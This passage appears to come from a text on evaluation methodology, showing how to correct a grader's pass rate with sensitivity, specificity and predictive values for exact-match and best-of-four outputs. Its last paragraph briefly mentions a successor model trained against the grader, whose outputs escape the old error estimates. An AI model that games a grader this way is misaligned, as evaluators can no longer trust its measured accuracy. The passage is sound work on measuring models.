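Evaluators can apply different conditions to different outputs. With short answers, they can count exact matches with the reference as right for any model, which is covariate shift on the text, and use the old error rates only for the rest. Suppose 40% of a successor's answers match exactly and the grader passes 35% of the others. If the grader's sensitivity on non-matching answers was 0.95 and its specificity 0.93, their estimated accuracy is (0.35 − 0.07)/0.88, or 0.32. The overall accuracy is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.32 = 0.59. The error rates must come from old answers that also failed to match, because non-matching answers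 are harder to grade than answers in general.

Evaluators can also combine the two conditions when the successor is a better model and its developers draw four answers to each question and keep one that the grader passes. They first run the successor without selection. If its pass rate is 0.76, the old error rates from the running example give an accuracy of 0.80, which implies that 95% of the answers that pass and 33% of those that fail are correct. Evaluators can then apply these predictive values to the selected answers. If questions are equally difficult, 99.7% of the selected answers pass and the estimated accuracy is about 0.945. Applying the old error rates directly to the selected answers would give an impossible accuracy of 1.14, and the predecessor's predictive values would give 0.87. This method requires access to the model without selection and, if questions differ in difficulty,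 separate calculations for easy and hard ones.

No such combination helps when a successor was trained against the grader, because that training can produce outputs that neither the old error rates nor the old predictive values describe. No combination helps with close preferences between strong models, long proofs or most agent work either. In all these cases, evaluators need new labels for a random sample of the successor's outputs.
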